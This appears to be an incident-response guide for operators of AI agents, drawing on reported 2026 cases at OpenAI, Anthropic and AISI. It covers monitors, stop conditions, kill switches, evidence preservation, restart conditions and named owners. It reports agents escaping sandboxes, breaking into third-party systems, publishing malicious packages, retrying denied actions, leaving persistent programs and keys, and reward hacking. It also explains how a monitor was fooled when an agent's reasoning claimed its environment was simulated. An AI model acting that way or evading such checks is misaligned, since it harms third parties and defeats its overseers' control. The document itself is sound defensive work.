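OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model trained to work on long tasks after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a run as well as the latest action. OpenAI says the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Letting the user decide is convenient for minor problems. But the user is also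 the person who most wants the task finished, so the operator should give decisions at the higher severity levels to somebody else.

If a block doesn't end the run, the agent can try again. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each proposed action that the user hasn't already allowed. When the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and keeps working. Anthropic replayed parts of its incidents a limited number of times with this classifier on. Claude Mythos 5 often tried to get round a denial with a similar action, which the classifier also denied. Claude Opus 4.7, the model that attacked the real company with the same name as its fictional target, generally gave up the attack. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do. An unattended agent has no user to ask, so its operator should set the run to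 end after the third consecutive denial.

During training, a model may learn to avoid whatever ends its runs. Anthropic modified the version of its classifier that it uses in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

### Testing monitors on old incidents

The developers have tested their monitors largely by running them on records of past incidents. The results are the developers' own claims about what a monitor would have done. OpenAI's figure of more than 30 hours' warning before the Hugging Face breach comes from such a test. OpenAI also tried the "auto-review" system from its coding product Codex, in which another model checks actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

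Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but it gives no rate. It gives more detail on two older systems, the auto-mode classifier and part of its offline monitoring, which reviews transcripts after the fact.

| Model in the incident | Share of actions auto mode would have denied | Result from the offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Missed; it flagged about 1% of actions |
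| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught; it flagged about half of the actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

The offline monitor missed the worst of the three incidents because it read the model's reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor classified the activity as permitted on that basis. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent of actions.

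Removing the reasoning from every record would make the monitor miss other incidents. In the internal research model's run, the monitor flagged only what the model wrote about its instructions, actions and results, and none of those items themselves. An operator that relies on such a monitor should run it on the record both with and without the reasoning and treat a flag on either version as an alert, although this will produce more false alarms.

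A monitor that would be useless in practice can also score well on an incident. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, not access tokens), probably because the prompts described a hacking exercise. In a hacking evaluation, they would end every run at the start, and Anthropic doesn't use them there. The classifiers also flagged more than 40 per cent of each model's turns when they scored the actions alone, so the prompt wasn't the only trigger.

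A test on a few harmful runs also can't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless ones, which matters a lot once an operator has thousands of runs a day.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs a day, and one run in 50,000 would do serious harm if nobody stopped it. Its monitor detects 90 per cent of harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Each pause costs $4,000 in staff time and lost work, and each true stop averts $500,000 of harm. These figures are illustrative.

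The operator then has an average of 0.2 harmful runs a day, or one every five days, of which the monitor catches 0.18. It also raises about 10 false alarms a day, because nearly all of the 10,000 runs are harmless. Only about 1.8 per cent of alerts are therefore genuine. A responder would see roughly 55 false alarms for every real one and might well conclude that the monitor doesn't work.

Pausing on every alert still saves money on average. The 10.18 pauses cost about $40,700 a day, and the true stops avert an average of $90,000 in harm. Pausing breaks even when the share of alerts that are genuine equals the cost of a pause divided by the harm that a true stop averts. Here that is $4,000 divided by $500,000, or 0.8 per cent, and the monitor's share is 1.8 per cent, more than twice as high.

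This result is more sensitive to its assumptions than it looks, though. The table shows how far each one can change, with the others held constant, before pausing on every alert loses money.

| Assumption | Starting value | Pausing loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harmful runs | 1 in 50,000 | Below about 1 in 112,000 |
| Detection of harmful runs | 90% | Below about 40% |
| False alarms on harmless runs | 0.1% | Above about 0.22% |
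| Cost of a pause | $4,000 | Above about $8,800 |
| Harm averted per true stop | $500,000 | Below about $226,000 |

Two smaller changes can also reverse the result together, although neither would alone. If the false alarm rate is 0.15 per cent and one run in 80,000 is harmful, the operator loses about $4,200 a day.

The cost of a pause depends on how much it stops. Pausing every run in a shared environment could easily cost more than $8,800, so a rule that does this needs a more accurate detector or a more serious event. The harm a pause prevents depends on how quickly it takes effect. Once the agent has done more than about 55 per cent of the damage, a pause no longer prevents enough harm to justify the cost of the false alarms, and when a database is deleted in nine seconds, a pause prevents almost none.

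The rate of harmful runs is the hardest figure to know. Anthropic's July search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, pausing would easily be worthwhile. In a later search of roughly 481 million transcripts of all kinds, Anthropic found seven such runs, or about one in 69 million. At that rate, with the other assumptions unchanged, pausing would be worthwhile only if the monitor raised fewer than about one false alarm in 600,000 runs. So an operator can't safely use a threshold from a hacking evaluation for ordinary office work.

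A quick human check before the pause can save money. Suppose a check costs $200 and clears 80 per cent of false alarms. The operator would then save about $30,000 a day after paying the reviewers. The saving disappears if reviewers dismiss more than about a third of genuine alerts, or if the delay leads to an extra $166,000 of harm per genuine alert. Both are plausible, and Anthropic's reviewers have already dismissed correct warnings about training environments. The operator should therefore allow a check only where the agent can't do much damage in the meantime.

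### A way for the agent to stop

An agent that finds its task impossible may try to stop by itself, and the operator should make sure it can. During a hacking exercise in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The model recognised the problem and used a command to abort the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluation harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its commands. By Anthropic's count, the model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

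Between those attempts, the model looked for other ways to complete the exercise. It reached the internet and broke into a machine belonging to an uninvolved third party, where it gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. Anthropic is less worried about this model's behaviour than the other models', largely because it kept trying to stop. If the command had worked, the model would have abandoned the exercise and the break-in would not have happened.

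The operator can test the exit before launch by giving a trial agent an impossible task and checking that the run ends when the agent asks to stop. The operator should also set up software outside the agent's harness to end the run and alert a person the first time a request to stop fails.

Giving agents an easy way to stop could encourage them to give up on tasks they could have solved. Anthropic had this worry when it trained Claude Mythos 5. It had built early versions of training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Some weak evidence suggested that these tasks made the model lazier, so Anthropic left them out of the final version. It now thinks that the tasks weren't particularly responsible for the laziness, and that omitting them was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

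Even so, an operator can't rely on the agent to stop. In another of the incidents, Anthropic's internal research model identified its target as real and stopped the attack. When Anthropic reran the model from around that point, it continued the attack in most reruns.

### Limits on time and tokens

In two of the four incidents, an ordinary limit on length stopped the agent. The Opus 4.6 run ended when the model used up its token budget, and the Claude Mythos 5 run ended when the session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. Anthropic describes no case among the four in which a person or a monitor ended the run.

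Shorter limits would have prevented some of the harm. Claude Mythos 5 published its package at around its 1,400th action. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the permitted target before it found the real company. A limit of 1,000 actions would have ended both runs before those attacks. That number is easy to choose in hindsight, and it would not have prevented earlier misconduct, such as Claude Mythos 5 reaching the internet, which it had done by its 30th action.

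Long runs are also riskier for reasons beyond the extra time they give the agent. Besides the rise in message-board use, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within bounds.

To measure how quickly an instruction can lose its effect, Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Repeating the scope during a run is therefore worthwhile, but it can't replace stopping the run.

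An operator can base its limits on trial runs. If successful trials finish within three hours, a six-hour limit leaves room for a slow run and ends one that has probably gone wrong. The operator should also set a token limit, because a fast agent can do a great deal in six hours. Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do will need longer runs, and OpenAI gave some of its agents far more room to reason than its products allow. Evaluators can still divide a long run into fixed periods. At the end of each period, the run stops unless a person compares the recent log with the permitted scope, repeats the scope to the agent and approves the next period.

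## Stopping the agents, keeping the evidence and restarting

When a stop condition fires, the operator has to end the run, contain anything the agent has already started, and decide when agents can restart. Ending the run can fail. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot at 09:50. A person acknowledged the top-priority alert at 10:05, but the run continued until 12:34, according to DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*. An automatic mechanism should have ended the run but didn't, and a staff member eventually stopped it by hand, according to Srugim's *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*.

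The agent mostly asked the chatbot for help with its research task, so the delay seems to have done little damage. An agent with a stolen credential could do far more damage in two and a half hours.

### The order of work

After a stop condition fires, the work should go in this order:

1. Halt the run.
2. Halt related runs and block new ones from starting.
3. Cut network access in both directions.
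4. Preserve the logs and the state of the machines.
5. Remove what the agents created.
6. Rebuild the systems they got into.

In conventional terms, the first three steps are containment, the fifth is eradication and the last is recovery. Containment shouldn't wait for the investigation. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the hacking evaluation at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of keys and passwords, took full control of a server and created a new administrator account. Some of the delay arose because responders first had to work out that an evaluation was causing the activity. They wouldn't have needed to identify the cause first under a rule that paused every run with access to the affected service.

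OpenAI has since built a faster way to halt a run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop any of them. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an ID. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. The model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of a stop order. The check doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers change often.

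OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of the system, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor orders the stop, so Control Room wouldn't have helped on 20 September unless something had triggered it. A smaller operator can build something similar by routing all its agents' model requests through one gateway that can refuse them.

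An agent that gets no output from its model can't choose any more actions, but programs it has already started may keep running. In July, agents left a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. Responders therefore need to cut network access as well. On 20 July, OpenAI initially blocked all outgoing connections from its research workloads, as well as the creation of new public entry points to its network. Agents had set up some of these entry points and may have exposed part of its internal infrastructure.

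Some related runs are hard to identify. Runs with the same task, model or credentials are obvious candidates, but responders should also include any run that can read something the stopped agent wrote, because agents at OpenAI and AISI left material that later agents used. If the operator queues its runs, new ones can start while responders are still ending the old ones. OpenAI had to block all launches of its hacking evaluation.

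What an agent leaves behind can cause trouble after the agent has gone. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six software containers that agents had created, disabled 311 package folders that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also reinstalled the machines they knew agents had compromised and began rebuilding the surrounding cluster, its database and its storage. Rebuilding is slow, but it removes things that responders haven't found.

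### How much to stop

An operator can stop one run, one type of task, everything that uses one model, or all its agents. OpenAI is developing tools that halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task, so that its responders can stop more than one run without stopping everything. The table shows what the insurer with the claims agent would lose under each choice.

| What stops | When this is enough | Cost to the insurer |
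|---|---|---|
| One run | The cause is peculiar to that run, such as a damaged claim file | One claim is late |
| One task type | Other tasks don't give agents the same access or the same obstacle | Staff write all the letters, while agents keep reading claims |
| One model | The behaviour appears with this model across different tasks | The insurer moves every task to another model or to staff |
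| Everything | Agents share a network, a credential or a way to leave messages, or nobody knows the cause | Staff handle urgent claims and the rest wait |

Suppose the insurer receives 1,200 claims a day. Its agents can process all of them, and its staff could handle 300 by hand. If everything stops for one day, 900 claims are left waiting. When the agents return and staff keep helping, the backlog shrinks by 300 a day and takes three days to clear. A five-day stop would leave 4,500 claims and take another 15 days to clear. But if the insurer stops only a task that produces 250 letters a day, its staff can cover the work and customers may not notice. (These figures are illustrative.)

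The insurer can reduce the harm to customers by deciding in advance which work people will take over first. A family that needs emergency accommodation after a fire can't wait three days, though most people claiming for a cracked phone can.

Switching to another model can keep the service running, but it solves the problem only if the first model caused it. If the task or the network is at fault, the replacement may do the same thing. In the AISI incident, models from two developers took unsanctioned actions during the same exercise. A research model carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

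In the first hour, responders usually don't know where the fault lies, so they should stop more than they think necessary and then release the parts that turn out to be unaffected. An unnecessary stop of a few hours delays some of the insurer's claims, but the insurer can't take back medical records that an agent has published.

A similar trade-off arises when the stopping system breaks. If Control Room goes down, it blocks every request for model output. According to Raj, OpenAI uses Control Room for research and has separate systems for taking down the models it serves to customers. For the insurer, blocking every request would turn a fault in the stopping system into an outage for customers. The insurer could reasonably let agents keep reading claims during a fault while blocking them from sending letters or changing records.

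### OpenAI's restart in July

OpenAI had to contain its agents twice in July. On 5 July, after its package service went down, responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the parts of the service that agents had exploited and restricted the requests they could make. It resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

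At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the public internet again through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same service. That afternoon they started a new message board, and within three days agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's repairs appear to have closed the old route. Its timeline records three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, all of which failed. These failures were good evidence about that route but very little evidence about any others. The agents still shared one service, and the evaluation still included tasks that no model had solved.

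If agents made the failed attempts, they were still looking for a way out before the hacking evaluations resumed, and that could have been a reason to wait. An operator should treat continued probing as a reason to keep agents stopped, even when the repair holds.

The second response, which began on 19 July, widened over ten days. OpenAI first stopped the active runs of the hacking evaluation. On 20 July it blocked the evaluation completely and cut the research environment off from the package service, which it later removed. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

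The late discovery suggests that OpenAI didn't have a complete list of what was running. Control Room partly addresses this by requiring every research job to register. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that it is safe to run. An operator without such a system can keep a register of runs and model versions and compare it with network records and the model provider's bills. It should do this before an incident, because staff who are busy responding to one will find it harder to track down a forgotten agent.

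### The hour at AISI

AISI responded much faster once it had an alert. On the morning of 28 July, the team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. It soon found that one agent had submitted malicious code to a public project. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. Over the following hours and days, it reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading.

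AISI had an easier job than OpenAI. AISI's agents hadn't broken out of their sandbox or attacked its internal systems, so it had no compromised network to rebuild. Stopping was still a good decision, because AISI acted on what it had found in a single run and worked out the extent later. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had identified the evaluation responsible and some of the misconduct in it, which was enough to make the same decision.

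### What to preserve

Ordinary security logs show logins, network connections and changes to files. An agent incident needs more:

- The prompts, including the standing instructions, the task and the permitted scope. Investigators can't tell whether an agent broke a rule without knowing what rules it had.
- The agent's reasoning, which can lead investigators to actions they would otherwise miss, even though it doesn't establish what the agent believed.
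- Every tool call and its result, with the time.
- The exact model version and its settings, including which safeguards were off.
- The agent's permissions at the time. Responders will start changing these within minutes, so they should copy them first if this doesn't delay the stop.
- Messages between agents, and a record of which runs could read them.
- The state of the machine, including its files and, if possible, its memory.

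The model version and machine state matter because investigators may want to rerun the agent from the middle of the incident, as Anthropic did. When OpenAI replayed some of its own incidents, it warned that the agent wouldn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions, partly because OpenAI couldn't perfectly reconstruct the environment. Copying the environment when the agent is stopped would reduce that problem, though the model's actions would still vary between attempts.

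Fast shutdown can destroy this evidence. Evaluators often delete a sandbox automatically when its run ends, and turning off a machine erases its memory. Responders can disconnect an ordinary computer from the network and leave it on. Preserving evidence is easier with an agent in one respect, because the operator can cut off the model without turning off the machine. CIOL notes that a job stopped by Control Room may keep running without model output. If the operator also cuts the network, responders can copy the machine's files and memory before deleting anything.

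If responders can't both preserve the machine and stop the agent quickly, they should stop the agent. They'll lose less evidence if software has been copying the prompts, reasoning and tool calls to separate storage throughout the run.

Accounts of OpenAI's first clean-up differ on what happened to the agents' messages. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI deleted the messages after the outage. OpenAI's technical report mentions preserving the service's storage but not deleting messages. Both could be accurate if responders kept a copy and deleted the live messages. Either way, the leaders handling the response didn't understand the significance of the messages before the evaluations restarted. An operator should have somebody read the preserved messages before approving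 a restart.

On 20 July, preserved files helped responders connect their investigation with the intrusion. Agents had stored material in an account on another company's service, and OpenAI set up a controlled process to save the public files before removing them. The saved files included Hugging Face credentials, which led responders to the connection. If they had deleted the files without saving them, they might have taken longer to learn that their own agents were responsible.

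The evidence can be dangerous because it may contain working credentials, malicious code and other people's data. It should be stored where no agent can reach it, especially since agents used leftover keys on 19 July. OpenAI moved the affected model checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations.

### Comparing three restarts

A restart condition is a requirement the operator must show it has met before stopped agents run again. OpenAI and Anthropic have both restarted agents gradually, but they divided the work differently.

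OpenAI's July response also covered research unrelated to hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume, with conditions on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk hacking evaluations needed individual clearance.

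In August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. On 18 August, many workloads involving Astra, then unreleased, had yet to move to more secure environments. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because some of it could help decide whether the rest was safe to resume.

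Reviewing each workload is slow, and OpenAI says the cost and delay to its research are great. The safeguards also need substantial computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much as the monitored models use to produce their output. The advantage of reviewing each workload is that approval for one task doesn't automatically extend to another with different access.

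Anthropic restarted its work in stages, according to the type of activity and its risk. It paused its internal hacking evaluations briefly, and restarted them after installing its blocking classifier, searching recent transcripts for escapes and moving high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation. It resumed evaluations by outside partners under its new requirements. Higher-risk training environments stayed paused for several weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that most reinforcement learning had resumed, while some environments were waiting for a manual review and others for an updated classifier. Recording a partial restart this way is useful because it shows what requirement each paused environment still has to meet.

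OpenAI tested its safeguards more directly before restoring limited access to the internal long-horizon model it had paused. It replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with the new monitoring in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. On 20 July, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version of the monitoring cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

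This was a reasonable test, but its result depends heavily on the severity scale. In one missed case, the model connected to other machines without good reason and tried but failed to connect to some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out. A scale that grades attempts as well as damage could put both above the lowest level. The operator should therefore grade missed actions on the scale it wrote before the incident. It should also include test cases that it did not use to design the safeguards, since a monitor can do well on the cases used in the design and still miss something new.

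An operator also has to decide whether to restart with the same model. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from a version saved before the model had learned the behaviour. A business that buys its model can't retrain it, but can often go back to an earlier version or keep the newer one away from the task that caused trouble.

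### The pause of September 2026

The pause that followed the incident of 20 September has ended. OpenAI first stopped the affected training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the wider pause hours after a separate disclosure on 25 September about agents and US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

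Confidence is a poor restart condition because nobody outside the company can check it and people inside may disagree about it. OpenAI's incident report gave more specific conditions. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes two: OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers try to break through the defences. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved. It planned to start a new run instead, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

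The review found that other agents, outside the original run, had also reached outside services through the same part of the network. The monitoring did not always assign those cases the expected severity. It sometimes classified an agent as contained because the agent had failed to get the information it was seeking, even though its requests had reached outside services. Mediafax reports that OpenAI added two independent blocks, each intended to be sufficient on its own.

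OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, but didn't announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses OpenAI's count of the pause's length. That count must start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the first run. If the wider pause began around the time OpenAI announced it, most of the work stopped for only about six days.

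OpenAI used its strongest models for the red-teaming, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Teams of agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before resuming. A similar test in early July might have found the second flaw in the package service, although OpenAI probably had weaker models then.

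In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI reported only that its tests had found no easy way onto the internet that its monitoring would also have missed. Difficult routes could still exist, as could escapes that the monitors would notice. Restarting on that basis is defensible only if noticing an escape leads quickly to a stop, which hadn't happened on 20 September. OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before the restart and announced Control Room in November.

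Independent checking has lagged behind the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

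More pauses are likely, and Condon reports that OpenAI expects them. By 24 November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each acknowledged specific pauses or delays for safety reasons, but neither had announced a general suspension of releases, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

### Restart conditions for an ordinary operator

An operator can turn this experience into conditions that somebody can check:

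1. Somebody who didn't make the repair has confirmed that it closes every known route.
2. Agents with instructions to find another way out have failed to do so in a supervised test at least as long as a normal run.
3. The monitor catches the original incident when responders replay the records, and gives it the right severity.
4. A test alert has stopped a run in the repaired environment within the time that the plan allows.
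5. Responders have accounted for every related run and model version, and have removed what the agents left behind.
6. The operator has recorded whether it will keep the model, return to an earlier version or replace it.

Most of these steps would be excessive for a small problem, such as one blocked request. They suit incidents at levels 3 and 4, where an agent has tried to get past a boundary or has affected somebody else.

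Even when the conditions are met, the first runs should be few and have less access than before. The insurer could let its agents read claims for two days while staff write the letters, then let the agents draft letters for staff to send. If an agent starts probing the boundary again during those days, the insurer should stop it and look for what the repair missed.

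## Naming the person who answers for the agents

Someone has to answer the page when a stop condition fires, and often a different person should decide whether stopped agents can run again. If the plan lists only "the AI team" as responsible, staff will have to work out who can do what while the agents are still running.

### Who decides what

| Role | What they decide | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
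| On-call responder | Whether to pause or end a run right now | The IT engineer with the pager |
| Incident lead | Who does what, and in what order, until the incident closes | A security manager |
| Accountable owner | Whether the agents should run at all, and with what scope and access | The head of claims |
| Person who decides on notices | Whom the insurer has to tell by law or contract | The general counsel |
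| Person who approves the restart | Whether the insurer has met its restart conditions | The chief risk officer |

Suppose a claims agent posts a customer's medical details on a public website at two in the morning. The on-call responder ends the run and cuts the network. The incident lead sends one engineer to copy the machine and another to look for related runs. The owner arranges for staff to take over urgent claims at eight, while the general counsel works out which notices are due. If one person had all these jobs, she might delay the notices while she looked for related runs.

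The responder shouldn't need anyone's permission to stop a run. If the responder had to consult lawyers first, the agents would keep working while the responder collected the facts the lawyers need to advise on a notice. In a small company one person may have several of these roles, but the plan should still list them separately so that she can hand one over if she is overloaded.

IAPP's *AI incident response plans* lists "Who can make the 'no-go' decision" among the questions staff should be able to answer. It recommends putting a specific person or team in charge of the plan, such as a chief risk officer or an AI governance committee. A committee can't answer a page within 15 minutes, although it can keep the plan up to date.

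### One incident lead

Conventional incident response puts one person in charge. The usual model is the Incident Command System, which firefighting agencies in California developed in the 1970s after wildfires that needed crews from many organisations. An incident commander directs the response and keeps any job they haven't delegated. Each responder reports to one supervisor, and command passes to another person only through an explicit handover.

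Software companies later adapted the system for outages. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes Google's version, in which a commander coordinates the response, an operations lead manages changes to the affected software and a communications lead keeps everyone else informed. Dividing the work this way prevents conflicting repairs and leaves the commander free to think about the whole incident. The commander doesn't have to be the most senior person or the best engineer.

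Appointing an incident lead works well for an outage, partly because responders can usually see the problem on the same screens. The evidence about an agent is more scattered. Security staff see the network traffic and logins, researchers know the task and the behaviour it normally produces, and safety staff are used to reading agents' reasoning and may recognise something from an earlier run. An incident lead from any of these teams could run the response competently and still misunderstand the incident.

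At OpenAI, responders found the agents' message board on 27 June, but response leaders didn't know about it or its significance in early July. OpenAI reports that an internal team had seen an agent using such a board around 26 May, along with instances of disallowed internet access.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the information didn't reach the leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Readers can't tell whether the team in May told anyone, or whether somebody heard and thought it unimportant. On 27 June, on-call staff "advised" that stopping the evaluation wasn't required, but OpenAI doesn't say whom they advised or who could have overruled them.

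OpenAI has since acknowledged that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It is adding a protocol for such behaviour to its incident plan. The protocol will specify which teams must join a response and who has the authority to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices and approve restoration. Separating these decisions is sensible because the people best placed to stop a run may not be the best judges of whether it's safe to restart.

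The plan OpenAI published in August doesn't name an individual for any of these decisions, though the internal version may. If the safety, security and research teams disagree about an alert, the plan's 30-minute rule favours a pause, but someone still has to order it. OpenAI partly solves this by letting paged responders end the experiments concerned.

An operator can keep a single incident lead and have the plan name one person from each team who must join the response within 30 minutes at level 3 or 4. Each of them tells the lead what the agent did outside its scope and whether their team has seen anything similar before. Asking about earlier cases might have brought up the May sighting at OpenAI, and the lead doesn't have to be an expert on models to ask.

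### A sample ownership entry

The insurer's entry for its claims agent could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agents covered | Every run of the claims agent, including tests |
| Owner | Ruth Hallam, head of claims |
| Deputy | Owen Pryce, claims systems manager, with the same powers |
| Hours covered | Hallam from 08:00 to 18:00 on weekdays; Pryce from 18:00 to 22:00, and from 08:00 to 22:00 at weekends |
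| Outside these hours | Agents may read claims only. A level 3 or 4 alert ends every run until 08:00 |
| Powers that need no further approval | Pause or end any run, cut network access, disable the agent's credentials, move work to staff, and spend up to $20,000 on outside responders |
| Decisions that belong to others | Restarting after a level 3 or 4 incident; notices to customers and authorities |
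| Time allowed to respond | 15 minutes at level 4, 30 minutes at level 3, 4 hours at level 2 |
| Who takes over | At levels 3 and 4, the pager calls Pryce after 5 minutes without an answer, and the head of IT after 10. Whoever answers has the owner's powers. If nobody answers, the runs end |
| Next review | In three months, or when anyone named here changes jobs |

During covered hours, the on-call responder gets the page at the same time as Hallam and doesn't wait for her before stopping a run. Hallam is the owner because she decides what work the agents do and can return it to her staff. A security engineer could stop the agents as quickly, but couldn't decide that the insurer should stop using them for claims.

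Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) similarly recommends, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. For an incident plan, the operator should choose a person, because a department has no particular member who must answer the phone and a supervising agent can't be held accountable. If the central list of agents includes each owner's name, responders who find an agent they don't recognise can look up whom to call.

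In one of the framework's case studies, the consultancy PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use of the system and for ensuring suitable human oversight. A separate team advises on risk, another builds and monitors the system, and subject specialists approve the text before anyone relies on it. This is a good division of ordinary duties. But because people check every draft, the system can do less harm unattended than an agent that sends letters, so its owner probably has less need of a deputy at night.

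### Two organisations, two owners

When a developer uses an evaluation partner, gaps can remain between the two companies even if each has a careful owner. Anthropic attributes the internet access described in its July disclosure to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and reports that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic's additional monitoring uncovered it. Anthropic says measures on both sides could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time. Both companies could also have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

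Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. On Monday 27 July, it notified Irregular and the three organisations that its models had attacked. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the delay did any harm. But a partner like Irregular may use the same environment for several customers, and during those four days it wouldn't have known to check the other customers' runs.

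A contract could deal with this in a few terms:

- Each company names an owner and a deputy, with phone numbers that work at any hour when a run is active.
- Before each evaluation, the partner's owner has somebody test whether the machines can reach the internet. The developer's owner confirms that the result matches the prompt.
- Either owner may stop any run without the other's agreement, and neither company owes the other money for a stop made in good faith.
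- An owner who stops a run tells the other within an hour.
- Both owners must agree before the run restarts.
- Each company keeps its logs and gives the other the relevant ones within a day.

Naming owners wouldn't necessarily have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because two owners can share a false belief about a network. The second term is more useful because it requires one person to test that belief and another to read the result. The Incident Command System also lets several organisations share command by having their leaders agree on joint objectives. This suits later work, such as the investigation and restart, but a stop is too urgent to wait for agreement.

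Many standard contracts probably leave out the power to stop a run. IMDA recommends that contracts with outside parties cover security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection, but doesn't list stopping authority. A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests checking whether agreements with model providers, evaluation vendors and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and spread to the customer's. It points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. The term on logs therefore matters, because a company without the logs can't investigate by itself.

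### When the owner has a launch deadline

The person who knows an agent best is often responsible for launching it. If she stops a run, everyone can see the delay, but there may be no sign of any incident she prevented.

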